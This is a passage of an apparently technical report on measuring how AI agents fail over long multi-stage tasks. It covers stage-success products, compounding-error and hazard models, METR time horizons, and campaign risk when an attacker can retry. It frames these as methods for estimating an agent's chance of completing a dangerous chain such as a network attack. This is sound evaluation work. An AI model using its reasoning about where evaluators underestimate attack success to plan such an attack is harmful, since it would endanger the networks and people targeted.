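Comparing the product of the stage rates only with the overall success rate isn't enough, because errors can cancel out. Suppose the product is 40% and the agent also succeeds in 40% of full runs, but half of those successes skip a stage. The agent then completes the prescribed route in only 20% of runs, half the predicted rate. On a network whose defenses block the other routes, the product would be twice the true success rate. Evaluators can catch this by comparing the product with the rate of success along the prescribed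 route and counting other successes separately.

Sometimes the product has no clear meaning. An agent may pass stage two with a solution that doesn't fit the checkpoint prepared for stage three, so the two rates describe stages that could never occur in the same run. Two reasonable ways of dividing the task may also give residuals with opposite signs, in which case Peng and colleagues advise reporting the range and drawing no conclusion about the direction of the error.

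When complete successes are too rare to check, evaluators can test a shorter part of the chain by starting the agent from a checkpoint and letting it run through two or more stages without interruption. Liu and colleagues did this with the robot trained to pass each stage. Multiplying the stage results predicted 91% success for grasping the wrench and then fitting it, but the robot managed both only 55.5% of the time, so most of the problem was in this part of the chain. For the four-stage agent, the predicted success rate over the last two stages, starting just after the blocking stage, is 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%. If only seven of 20 such runs succeeded, that would be strong evidence of a bad hand-over between those two stages. If the agent never passes the blocking stage, though, no test can show how well it would continue from its own work there, because any checkpoint beyond that stage must come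 from someone else's work.

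## Do errors compound at a constant rate per step?

A compounding-error model doesn't need a result for every stage, because it predicts success on the whole chain from a single error rate. The simplest version is

success rate = pⁿ

where p is the chance of completing one step and n is the number of steps. An agent that completes 95% of its steps would finish a 100-step task only 0.6% of the time.

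The constant-rate model assumes equal steps, independent errors and no recovery. Under these assumptions, the hazard, which is the chance of failing at the next step given no failure so far, is 1 − p at every step, where p is the chance of succeeding at a step.

### A series system with identical parts

Reliability engineers use the same arithmetic for a series system, a machine that works only if every part works. If the parts fail independently, the machine's reliability is the product of the parts' reliabilities, R₁ × R₂ × … × Rₙ. If all n parts have the same reliability p, the product is pⁿ. A machine with 100 parts that each have a 99% chance of lasting the year therefore has a 37% chance of lasting the year.

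Engineers often write the constant-rate case as R(t) = e^(−λt), where R(t) is the probability of no failure by time t and λ is the failure rate. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) applies this formula to AI agents by replacing time with task length. If length is the number of steps, n, and each step succeeds with probability p, setting λ to −ln p gives pⁿ exactly.

To find the length at which success falls to one half, set pⁿ = 0.5 and take logarithms:

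n = ln 0.5 ÷ ln p

For 99% accuracy, that is −0.6931 ÷ −0.01005, or 69 steps. Any other target success rate can replace the 0.5.

| Accuracy per step | Steps until success falls to 50% | Steps until success falls to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 10 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 105 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 1,054 |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) draws an optimistic conclusion from this formula. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% looks like a tiny gain on a single-step test, but it makes the feasible task ten times as long.

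The same sensitivity makes the formula risky for forecasting. Suppose an evaluator tests 100 separate steps and sees one error. The exact 95% confidence interval for the error rate is 0.025% to 5.4%, so the task length at which the success rate falls to one half could be from 12 steps to about 2,700, even if all three assumptions hold.

### Accuracy over a long task

Sinha and colleagues tested whether accuracy stays constant, using a task that needs almost no planning or knowledge. They gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. On every turn they named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. In the main tests, Qwen3 and Gemma3 models had to answer without reasoning first.

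All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. Constant accuracy would have to be below 95.5% per turn to produce that result, so first-turn accuracy was a poor guide to the rest of the task.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones, controlling what share were wrong. They then measured accuracy at turn 100, counting only whether the model added the new number correctly to the previous total. With a fully correct history, smaller models were still less accurate than at the start, while models with more than 200 billion parameters stayed close to perfect. Errors in the history lowered accuracy for models of every size, and more errors lowered it further. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning.

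In a strict chain, self-conditioning can't reduce the end-to-end success that pⁿ estimates, because a run with an error in its history has already failed. It does reduce the number of later steps the agent gets right, and it makes recovery harder where recovery is possible. Only the decline in accuracy with a correct history shows that the hazard itself rises.

Reasoning models did much better. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were about equally accurate at turn 100 however many of the earlier answers were wrong, and their written reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. Without reasoning, even large models couldn't add more than six numbers in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. OpenAI's GPT-5, the best of the models tested in 2025, could add 2,176 with reasoning. If the error rate is constant, that means about one error in 10,000 additions.

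But reasoning doesn't always protect a model from earlier errors. *Contextual Drag* (2026) tested 11 reasoning models on problems in mathematics, science and code, and found that they did worse after seeing a failed attempt than when starting fresh. The effect was smaller in the strongest models, but labelling the attempt as wrong did not generally remove it. When an agent is stuck on one part of a long task and can still see its own failed attempts, its situation is more like this than like adding up a list of numbers.

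Real agents also leave errors in their environment. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) points out that the experiments on self-conditioning used invented histories with no actual environment. If an agent has corrupted a file, deleting the mistake from its history does not repair the file.

Some evidence favours a roughly constant rate. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested nine older models on four artificial tasks. A constant-rate curve fitted the decline better than a straight line or a sudden threshold in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. But within long runs, average step accuracy fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last. Mittal interprets this as a rising hazard, though the averages appear to include steps taken after a run's first mistake, so some of the fall may come from runs that had already gone wrong.

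Mittal's most agent-like task, following a hidden chain of links with a search tool, fits the formula badly. DeepSeek-V3 succeeded on 67% of eight-link chains, which implies 95% accuracy per link. At that rate it should have completed 82% of four-link chains and 45% of sixteen-link ones, but it completed 100% and 27%. A constant rate therefore underestimates this model's success on short chains and overestimates it on long ones.

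### Ten models and 23,392 runs

Khanal and colleagues ran ten open-weight models on 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing, making 23,392 attempts in all. They grouped the tasks by how long a person would need, from under five minutes to over two hours, and concluded that success falls faster with task length than a constant error rate predicts.

The paper supports this with two examples, Qwen3 30B on long tasks and Mistral Nemo on medium ones. In both, medium tasks count as twice as long as short ones and long tasks as four times as long, so the predicted success rate is the short-task rate squared for medium tasks and raised to the fourth power for long ones. The next table applies the same rule to all ten models.

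| Model | Short | Medium, predicted | Medium, actual | Long, predicted | Long, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 92.9% | 86.3% | 92.9% | 74.5% | 84.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 93.9% | 88.2% | 96.0% | 77.7% | 78.8% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9% | 88.2% | 93.9% | 77.7% | 81.8% |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 94.9% | 90.1% | 89.9% | 81.1% | 78.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 80.8% | 65.3% | 59.6% | 42.6% | 44.4% |
| Mistral 24B | 73.7% | 54.3% | 52.5% | 29.5% | 62.6% |
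| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.7% | 55.8% | 44.4% | 31.1% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3 30B | 75.8% | 57.5% | 47.5% | 33.0% | 22.2% |
| Mistral Nemo | 53.5% | 28.6% | 12.1% | 8.2% | 12.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.3% | 6.4% | 9.1% | 0.4% | 2.0% |
| Average | 76.3% | 62.1% | 59.8% | 45.6% | 50.5% |

Six of the ten models did worse on medium tasks than a constant error rate would predict, but only two did on long tasks. Average success was slightly below the prediction on medium tasks and above it on long ones. Mistral Nemo, one of the paper's two examples of unusually fast decline, beat the prediction on long tasks. Average success on the longest tasks was 52.1%, slightly higher than on long tasks, whereas a constant rate would have meant a further fall.

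Most of the gaps could be due to chance, because raising a success rate to the fourth power magnifies its margin of error. Given the margins of error in the paper, only two of the twenty gaps are clearly real. Mistral Nemo did worse than predicted on medium tasks, and Mistral 24B did better than predicted on long ones. The claim that success falls faster than a constant error rate predicts therefore holds for some models at some lengths, but not on average.

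The assumed lengths are also doubtful, since human time is a poor measure of the number of steps. Document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, while software tasks of the same duration need 15 to 25. Average partial credit in software fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, but in document processing it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71.

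GLM-4.5 Air also failed earlier on longer tasks. The share of its runs that ended before completing the first subtask rose from 1% on short tasks to 25% on the longest. A constant error rate per step would have predicted no change if the first subtasks were similar in both groups, so the opening of a long task is probably harder than the opening of a short one.

### Where agents break down

If errors compound at a constant rate per step, the success rate falls by the most percentage points at the beginning. At 90% accuracy per step, the first five steps lower the success rate by 41 points and the next five lower it by 24. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) found nearly the opposite with their HORIZON benchmark. Success stayed steady or fell gently as they lengthened the tasks, then dropped sharply.

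HORIZON lengthens tasks by inserting necessary steps or by combining several tasks into one. It tests GPT-5-mini and Claude-4-Sonnet on websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated robot. Performance collapsed after a few extensions on websites but held up for longer on operating systems and databases. An extension can add several actions, and the number varies, so the hazard per action can't be calculated from the curves. But they show that an error rate measured in one domain is a poor guide to the rate in another.

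An AI judge classified the failures, and it agreed closely with a human on 40 failed runs. Poor planning, limited memory and forgotten instructions were prominent causes. An agent that forgets a restriction given at the start, such as never touching a particular database, may break it only after many correct steps. The risk then depends on how much has happened since the instruction, and a fixed error rate per step doesn't account for that.

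Failures can also cluster in particular tasks. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on chains of up to 20 subtasks that involved sending requests to simulated online services. Excluding two groups of tasks that no model could finish at full length, the models passed 74.4% of the 20-subtask chains, compared with the 41.4% predicted by multiplying the success rates on separate subtasks.

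Selective scoring probably explains part of this gap. A chain's score depends only on the final subtask and the earlier results that later work needs, and the median successful run took 14 tool calls. The agents were therefore not completing 20 separate steps, so an exponent of 20 was too high.

The average of 74.4% is also misleading, because about three-quarters of the failures came from two of the nine chains. The models passed about 11% of runs on those two chains and 92% on the other seven (calculated from the published counts), so no single error rate describes both groups. Nearly all the failures on the two hard chains came at the end, when the agent had done the work correctly but gave a final answer that the scorer rejected.

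In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had another model read the records of 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. The fault that led to failure typically appeared 18% of the way through the run. If the chance of error were the same at every step, first errors would come that early only on tasks that the agents completed about 3% of the time. The agents may have succeeded that rarely, or early decisions may have been riskier than later ones. Failed runs may also continue for a long time after the fault, which would lower the 18% figure.

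### Recovery and redundancy

If an agent repairs a share r of its errors before they do lasting harm, its chance of getting past each step becomes

p + (1 − p) × r

If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, its chance of completing a task falls to one half at 69 steps. Repairing half of its errors raises the per-step success rate to 99.5% and doubles that length to 138 steps. Repairing nine in ten raises it to 693 steps, the same as if the agent had made one-tenth as many errors in the first place.

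Agents recover from some errors. *When to Intervene?* (2026) studied 727 runs that contained at least one error. Agents completed the task in 60.0% of the runs in which they recovered from every error and in 20.6% of those in which they recovered from none, so an unrepaired error does not always make the agent fail the task. Some of the 39-point difference may arise because recovery is easier on easy tasks.

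The recovery rate isn't constant either. Agents that had already met an error recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type, compared with 47.5% of errors of a different type. In 72% of the 95 failed multi-agent runs, the record contained evidence against the error, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The figures from the failed runs can't give an overall recovery rate, because they exclude runs that were rescued by a successful repair.

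Redundancy means having several components do the same job, so that one failure doesn't stop the system. If a reliable check can identify a correct answer, the system can retry a step until it succeeds, as with pass@k. Without such a check, it can generate several answers and vote among them.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used voting to solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. The paper's system, MAKER, called a language model separately for each move and gave it only the general strategy, the current position and the previous move. It discarded answers that were badly formatted or unusually long, and kept collecting answers until one was three votes ahead of every other.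 MAKER solved the puzzle without a wrong move using GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does not reason before answering.

If the right answer competes with only one wrong answer, and the winner must lead by k votes, the chance of choosing correctly at each step is

pᵏ ÷ (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

Raising this to the power of 1,048,575 gives the chance of solving the whole puzzle.

| Lead required | Success if each answer is 99% accurate | Success if each answer is 99.9% accurate |
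|---|---|---|
| 1 vote (no redundancy) | Almost zero | Almost zero |
| 2 votes | Almost zero | 35% |
| 3 votes | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 votes | 98.9% | Over 99.9% |

MAKER's design made the model's assumptions nearly true. Each call started afresh, so no long history could lower accuracy, and error rates hardly changed as the researchers added disks. When they tested the same 10,000 random moves twice, no move was wrong both times. Sinha and colleagues gained very little from voting in their running-total task, perhaps because every vote came from the same long history.

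Voting helps only when the right answer is the most likely one. Even on this uniform puzzle, one move took 18 rounds of sampling, and Meyerson and colleagues warn that a single step with an unusually high error rate can make a long task fail. In the four-stage example, the agent passes stage two only 20% of the time. If its wrong answers there all agree, requiring a three-vote lead lowers that pass rate to 1.5%. The agent then passes the other three stages almost every time, but its end-to-end success rate falls from 13% to 1.5%.

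### How one blocking stage defeats the formula

The four-stage agent's rates of 0.9, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9 average 0.7. Putting that average into the formula gives 0.7⁴ = 24%, nearly twice the true rate of 13%. Unequal rates always make the formula overestimate, because for a given average, the product is highest when all the rates are equal. The formula works well here without the blocking stage. If that stage's rate rose from 0.2 to 0.8, the average would be 0.85 and the formula would predict 52%, which matches the true rate to the nearest percent.

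A blocking stage can be even harder to notice in a long chain. Suppose an agent passes each of 31 steps 99.9% of the time but always fails one other step. Its average step accuracy is 96.8%, so the formula predicts that it will finish 35% of its runs, when the actual rate is 0%.

Estimating p from unaided runs doesn't reliably solve this. For the four-stage agent, dividing all the stages passed by all the stages attempted gives about 61%, and 0.61⁴ is 14%, close to the true end-to-end rate of 13%. But if the same weak stage came last, the agent would pass many easy stages before reaching it, so the measured rate would rise to 73% and the prediction to 29%, while the true rate would stay the same.

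### Using the formula as a baseline

*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long tasks, concludes that independent compounding is "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". The model shows how much success would fall if only the length of the task changed. Results better than it predicts suggest recovery, shortcuts or steps that tend to succeed together, while worse results suggest a blocking stage or accuracy that declines over the run. These effects can cancel out, so a good fit doesn't prove that the failure rate per step is constant.

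The baseline is most useful when the steps are similar and the evaluator has measured accuracy at several points in the task. It can't identify the step that stops an agent or predict success on a longer chain that needs new skills. The four-stage agent's 13% success rate is equivalent to a constant 60% per stage, which would give 1.7% on an eight-stage chain. But the true rate would be 8.5% if the agent passed each of the four new stages 90% of the time, and zero if it always failed one of them.

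## What can success rates on longer tasks reveal about failure within a task?

To forecast how an agent would do on a long chain, evaluators can look at how its success rate changes with task length. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, publishes the best-known data of this kind. Several researchers have used the data to ask whether agents become more or less likely to fail as a task goes on. The data alone can't settle that question, because METR's long tasks are different tasks from its short ones and may be harder from the start.

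### METR's time horizon

Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR pays skilled professionals to do each task and records how long they take. It runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the agent's success rate from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the predicted success rate is 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures how difficult a task the agent can do, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

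The fitted curve, which statisticians call log-logistic, is

success rate = 1 ÷ [1 + (t ÷ h)^β]

where t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls. If β is 1, the agent succeeds 80% of the time at a quarter of its horizon and 20% of the time at four times its horizon.

Version 1.1 of the test, from January 2026, has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR normally runs each task six times. The longest horizon METR had listed by May 2026 was at least 16 hours, for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, which is wide because only five of the tasks take people 16 hours or more. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

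METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on these tasks. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not set an upper bound on the model's abilities. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added far longer and more open-ended tasks in its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

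The human times are uncertain too. METR (2026) had measured times for only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more when it released version 1.1, and used estimates for the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a plausible systematic error in the human times could raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is less uncertain than any single horizon.

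### From a constant hazard to a declining one

In Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord suggested a simple explanation for the curve, that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute the task would take a human, as in the constant-error formula. If so, each agent has a half-life equal to its 50% horizon, and doubling a task's length squares the success rate. The 80% horizon should then be ln 0.8 ÷ ln 0.5, or 32%, of the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, so its predicted 80% horizon was 19 minutes, compared with the 15 minutes METR measured.

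The formula did not fit people as well. About half of METR's human attempts succeeded at 1.5 hours, and more than 20% still succeeded at 12 hours. A constant hazard would predict 0.4% at 12 hours, which is eight half-lives, although Ord's essay gives the prediction as 6.25%. Ord suggested that people may be better at repairing mistakes. He also noted that pooling people of different abilities would make success fall more slowly, even if each person had a constant hazard.

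In January 2026, Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, which engineers use for parts that wear out:

success rate = e^(−(t ÷ s)^k)

Here s is a time scale and k is the shape. The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls over time if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. In Hamilton's fits, leading models had shapes of 0.6 to 0.9, and people had a shape of about 0.37. This seemed to mean that agents become less likely to fail the further they get into a task. In February, Ord accepted this in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and gave up the constant-hazard model, mainly because every model's shape was significantly below 1.

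METR's log-logistic curve fitted the same data slightly better than the Weibull curve did. The next table shows why it is hard to choose between them, using three curves that each have a 50% horizon of one hour.

| Curve | Success at 15 minutes | Success at 4 hours | Success at 16 hours | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 84% | 6% | 0.002% | 52 seconds |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 74% | 20% | 2.6% | 3 seconds |
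| Log-logistic, β = 1 | 80% | 20% | 5.9% | 36 seconds |

The Weibull and log-logistic curves are close together from 15 minutes to four hours, where most of the evidence would be, but their 99% horizons differ by a factor of 12. Ord reports a factor of about 20 on METR's data. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, partly because a few broken tasks could change it greatly. For a long attack, the low-success end of the curve matters more, since an attacker who can retry may need only a small chance of success. At 16 hours, the log-logistic curve gives more than twice the Weibull's success rate, and the constant-hazard curve gives a rate of almost zero.

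### How a mix of easy and hard tasks imitates a falling hazard

Differences between tasks can also make a curve flatten as tasks get longer. Suppose half the tasks of every length are easy for an agent and half are hard. The agent has a 90% chance of getting through each hour of an easy task and a 30% chance for each hour of a hard one, and neither chance changes as the task goes on.

| Length of task | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Average success | Apparent chance of failing in the last hour |
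|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90% | 30% | 60% | 40% |
| 2 hours | 81% | 9% | 45% | 25% |
| 3 hours | 73% | 3% | 38% | 16% |
| 4 hours | 66% | 1% | 33% | 12% |

An evaluator who saw only the average success rate would conclude that the agent's hazard falls from 40% to 12% an hour, although it is constant on every task. The hard tasks supply a quarter of the successes at one hour and about 1% at four hours, so the average falls more and more slowly, at a rate set by the easy tasks.

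Demographers have known about this effect since the 1970s. Zhao (2026) works out its consequences for time horizons in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. In this model, every task has a difficulty that multiplies its hazard, and the mix of difficulties is the same at every length. A log-logistic curve with a given β can come from tasks with any within-task shape k of at least β. If β is 0.8, hazards that fall slightly (k = 0.8), stay constant (k = 1) or rise steeply (k = 2) can all produce exactly the same curve, each with a different mix of easy and hard tasks.

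The same rule applies to the Weibull fits. A fitted shape of 0.6 shows only that the true within-task shape is 0.6 or more, so Hamilton's result can't rule out a rising hazard. Testing more tasks wouldn't help, because the competing explanations predict the same curve.

METR's tasks do differ greatly. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes always succeeds on about a third, always fails on another third, and has mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) therefore models a task's difficulty for AI separately from the human time. In its results for 26 AI systems, difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes of human time and then rises steadily. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is thus a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes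 to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

### What repeated runs of the same task add

Running each task twice shows how much tasks differ. In the two-group example, the agent succeeds in both runs on 66% of the easy two-hour tasks and 1% of the hard ones, an average of 33%. If every two-hour task had the average success rate of 45%, both runs would succeed only 20% of the time.

That 33% is also the average success rate for a single run at four hours. With a constant hazard, two separate runs of two hours carry the same total risk as one run of four hours. If the hazard rises during a task, the second half of a four-hour run is riskier than a fresh two-hour run, so the pair does better. Zhao turns this into a formula for the shape:

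chance that two runs of length t both succeed = single-run success rate at length 2^(1/k) × t

The multiplier is 2 for a constant hazard, 1.41 if k is 2, and about 3.2 if k is 0.6. An evaluator with both curves can therefore calculate k from how far apart they are, which isn't possible with the single-run curve alone.

This calculation requires the two runs to be independent for any given task. Runs that share a faulty server or a brief software problem tend to succeed or fail together, which brings the two curves closer and makes the hazard appear to rise. Zhao therefore also compares runs that METR launched at different times.

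### The first hour of a long task

Even with repeated runs, the calculation depends on what Zhao calls the prefix assumption, that the first part of a long task is as hard as a short task of that length. Suppose an agent succeeds on 90% of one-hour tasks. On two-hour tasks, it gets through each hour 80% of the time, so it finishes 64% of them. An evaluator who makes the prefix assumption would calculate a 71% chance of surviving the second hour (0.64 ÷ 0.90). The hazard would seem to rise from 10% in the first hour to 29% in the second, when it was 20% in both.

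This mistake is almost never detectable from final results. If success falls as tasks get longer, a single survival curve can fit all the results, as though every long task began with a short one. Zhao proves that no statistical method can then distinguish this model from the truth using final outcomes alone. There are a few exceptions, such as a higher success rate on a longer task, which would contradict the assumption.

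Evaluators can test the assumption by recording whether each run is still correct at a fixed checkpoint. The agent reaches this checkpoint through its own work, whereas at a prepared checkpoint evaluators supply the earlier work and start the agent from there. In the example, evaluators checking after the first hour would find 80% of runs on the two-hour tasks still correct, instead of the expected 90%. The two sets of tasks must have comparable beginnings, and the strictest test uses the same problem at two lengths.

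### The same 24 steps in a longer task

Zhao ran this strict test on a chain of simple arithmetic. The model received a starting number and two lists of numbers. At each step, it multiplied the latest result by the next number in one list and added the next number in the other. A 24-step problem was the first half of a 48-step one. In the pilot, the small open-weight model Qwen3-8B attempted 100 problems eight times at each length, reasoning before it answered.

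The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs (87%) when the task ended there, and in 573 of 800 (72%) when the task had 48 steps. It did better with the shorter version on 65 problems, worse on 17 and equally well on 18. Every later experiment used new problems and showed a gap in the same direction.

| Experiment | Lengths compared | Advantage of the shorter task on the shared steps | 95% interval |
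|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 steps | 15.5 points | 10.7 to 20.1 |
| Second experiment, same sampling settings | 24 and 48 steps | 14.0 points | 9.8 to 18.4 |
| Second experiment, recommended settings | 24 and 48 steps | 12.8 points | 8.3 to 17.6 |
| Third experiment, recommended settings | 24 and 48 steps | 9.5 points | 5.1 to 14.1 |
| Fourth experiment, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b | 48 and 96 steps | 31.5 points | 26.0 to 36.7 |

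With the recommended settings, Qwen3-8B did equally well on the first six steps at both lengths. Most of the gap appeared in steps 19 to 24. Of the runs that reached those steps correctly in the second experiment, 1.8% failed there when the task ended at step 24 and 13.4% failed there when it continued to step 48.

To find the cause, Zhao gave the models the longer lists but asked for only the first half of the values. On Qwen3-8B, longer lists alone accounted for a loss of 11.5 points, and asking for more steps added only 1.3 points, which could be chance. These losses add up to more than the 9.5-point total because the intermediate tests needed an instruction to output only the first half, which seemed to help slightly. On gpt-oss-20b, longer lists accounted for 16.9 points, about half of the total loss, and asking for more steps accounted for 11.4.

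For Qwen3-8B, the longer lists added only 144 tokens to the prompt. They also led the model to write 1.42 times as much text, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model had more trouble finding the right entry or lost track during its longer reasoning. Some of the drop on gpt-oss-20b came from answers that the scoring program couldn't parse. Even if every such 96-step answer had begun with 48 correct steps, the gap would still have been at least 22.8 points.

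Results from the long task alone also show a real rise in hazard as the task proceeds. If the hazard were constant, the chance of completing 48 steps would be the square of the chance of completing the first 24. In the pilot, it averaged 49.5 percentage points below that square, so on at least some problems the hazard was higher in the second half. The same check on gpt-oss-20b at 96 steps gave a shortfall of 13.2 points.

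In another test, Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct result of step 24 and asked for steps 25 to 48 as a new problem. The error rate returned to about its level in an ordinary 24-step task. Starting an agent from a prepared checkpoint halfway through a chain could have the same effect, in which case its score on the later stages would overstate how well it handles them in a full run.

Both models are small, and the task involved no tools, files or changing environment. The results show that the prefix assumption can fail, but not how large the error would be for a leading agent on a network attack. Zhao leaves open whether longer agent tasks present more material at the start.

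### METR's data again

Zhao then applied the two-run method to METR's published results, on five main assumptions:

- Runs of the same task are independent.
- The mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length.
- The single-run curve is log-logistic.
- METR's choices about which runs to repeat or discard have nothing to do with their results.
- Long tasks begin like short ones.

Zhao could not confirm any of these from METR's data, and the arithmetic experiments show that the last can be false.

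On these assumptions, none of the main analyses found a declining hazard, and many found a rising one for leading models, defined as those with horizons of at least 100 minutes. GPT-5's estimated shape in version 1.1 is about 2.2, based on runs launched at different times. It is therefore as likely to succeed twice on a task as to succeed once on a task 1.36 times as long. With a constant hazard, the figure would be 2. Hamilton's curves had indicated a declining hazard because they represented differences between tasks as changes within them.

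The evidence for a rising hazard is uneven. When Zhao used runs launched at different times, the 95% intervals excluded a constant hazard for all five leading models in the original version of METR's test. In version 1.1, only five leading models had enough data for this comparison, and the intervals excluded a constant hazard for three of them. When Zhao used every pair of runs but kept only tasks with measured human times, the intervals did not exclude a constant hazard for any of the ten leading models in version 1.1.

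A shape above 1 also has two possible explanations that METR's data can't distinguish. Agents may become more likely to fail as a task goes on, or tasks that take people twice as long may be more than twice as risky for an agent from the start. The arithmetic experiments showed both effects.

### Extrapolating from short tasks to a long dangerous chain

METR's curve is a reasonable guide to an agent's average success on new tasks of the same kind and within the same range of lengths, but a poor guide to its success on any one chain. In the two-group example, the agent's average success rate on four-hour tasks is 33%, but no single task has that rate. The agent succeeds on 66% of its runs at the easy tasks and 1% at the hard ones. A dangerous chain is a single task, or a few, and only runs on the chain itself can show which group it belongs to.

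The Last Ones, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours, is close to the limit of what METR's version 1.1 can predict. If the hazard is constant, the 8.5 to 55 hour interval for the early Mythos Preview implies a success rate between 20% and 78% on a 20-hour task. In AISI's tests, two versions of the model completed three and six of ten runs. Both results fall within that range, but so would any result that wasn't very low or very high.

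The choice of curve also matters for longer chains. If the 50% horizon is exactly 16 hours, the predicted success rate on a 100-hour task is 1.3% with a constant hazard, 12.5% with a Weibull curve with a shape of 0.6, and 13.8% with a log-logistic curve with β equal to 1. Assuming a constant hazard could therefore make a long attack look almost impossible, when another curve based on the same evidence would put its chance of success at about one in eight.

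A change in the kind of work can matter more than either. METR's version 1.1 tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR found that agents did worse on messier work. Newsroom America reports that METR's November update included tasks that need judgement, such as designing new AI evaluations, and that METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful. If one stage of a chain needs such judgement, it could stop an agent that has a long time horizon on software tasks. But an attack made up of familiar technical work could be easier for an agent than the time a human would need suggests.

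Evaluators also can't tell from the curve which stages of a chain are risky. A flattening curve doesn't mean that an agent that gets through the early stages will probably finish, nor does a steep one mean that mistakes are building up. To find out, evaluators could run a full 32-step attack and a version that ends at step 16, with the same network and opening steps, and compare how often the agent passes step 16 in each. Zhao's tests used 800 runs at each length. At 100 million tokens per run, that many runs of the longer version would use up to 80 billion tokens. For now, a test of that size would be practical only on much shorter chains.

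## What does a record of failed tests prove if the agent can try again?

A few dozen short tests take far less compute than 800 long runs, but on a hard chain they may all fail. This happened in 2024 when Phuong and colleagues applied the milestone method to a four-stage task called "Implement paper". They ran Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra ten times each on every stage, starting from a prepared checkpoint, and each model failed all 40 of its tests. From this, they put the chance of completing the task in one run below one in 2,700.

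An attacker wouldn't stop after one run. A campaign is a series of attempts on the same chain within a total budget, and campaign risk is the chance that the agent completes the chain before the budget runs out. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) works out how much campaign risk a record of failures can rule out. The answer depends mostly on what the agent loses when it fails.

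### What a failed attempt erases

The reset rule describes what progress an agent loses when an attempt fails. An intruder has to start again if defenders notice the intrusion, change every password and rebuild the machines, but an intruder who goes unnoticed keeps the stolen passwords and can try the next machine again tomorrow.

In the model that Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues use, an attempt is one try at one stage. A success takes the agent to the next stage, and a failure sends it back to the last save point, or to the start if there is none. The budget counts attempts, so a run that passes three stages and fails the fourth uses four attempts. With no save points, every failure erases all progress (full reset). With a save point after every stage, a failure uses up one attempt but erases no progress (full retention).

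Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of passing each of four stages. If every failure sends it back to the first stage, it needs about 11,000 stage attempts on average to finish, because it must pass all four in a row. If it keeps its progress, it needs an average of ten attempts per stage, or 40 in all.

### Counting the ways to finish

Under full reset, the agent finishes a four-stage chain only by making four successful attempts in a row. In a budget of B attempts, that series can end at attempt 4, attempt 5, and so on up to attempt B, which makes B − 3 possible endings. The chance of success at any particular ending is at most p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄, where each p is the chance of passing one stage. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so

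campaign risk ≤ (B − 3) × p₁p₂p₃p₄

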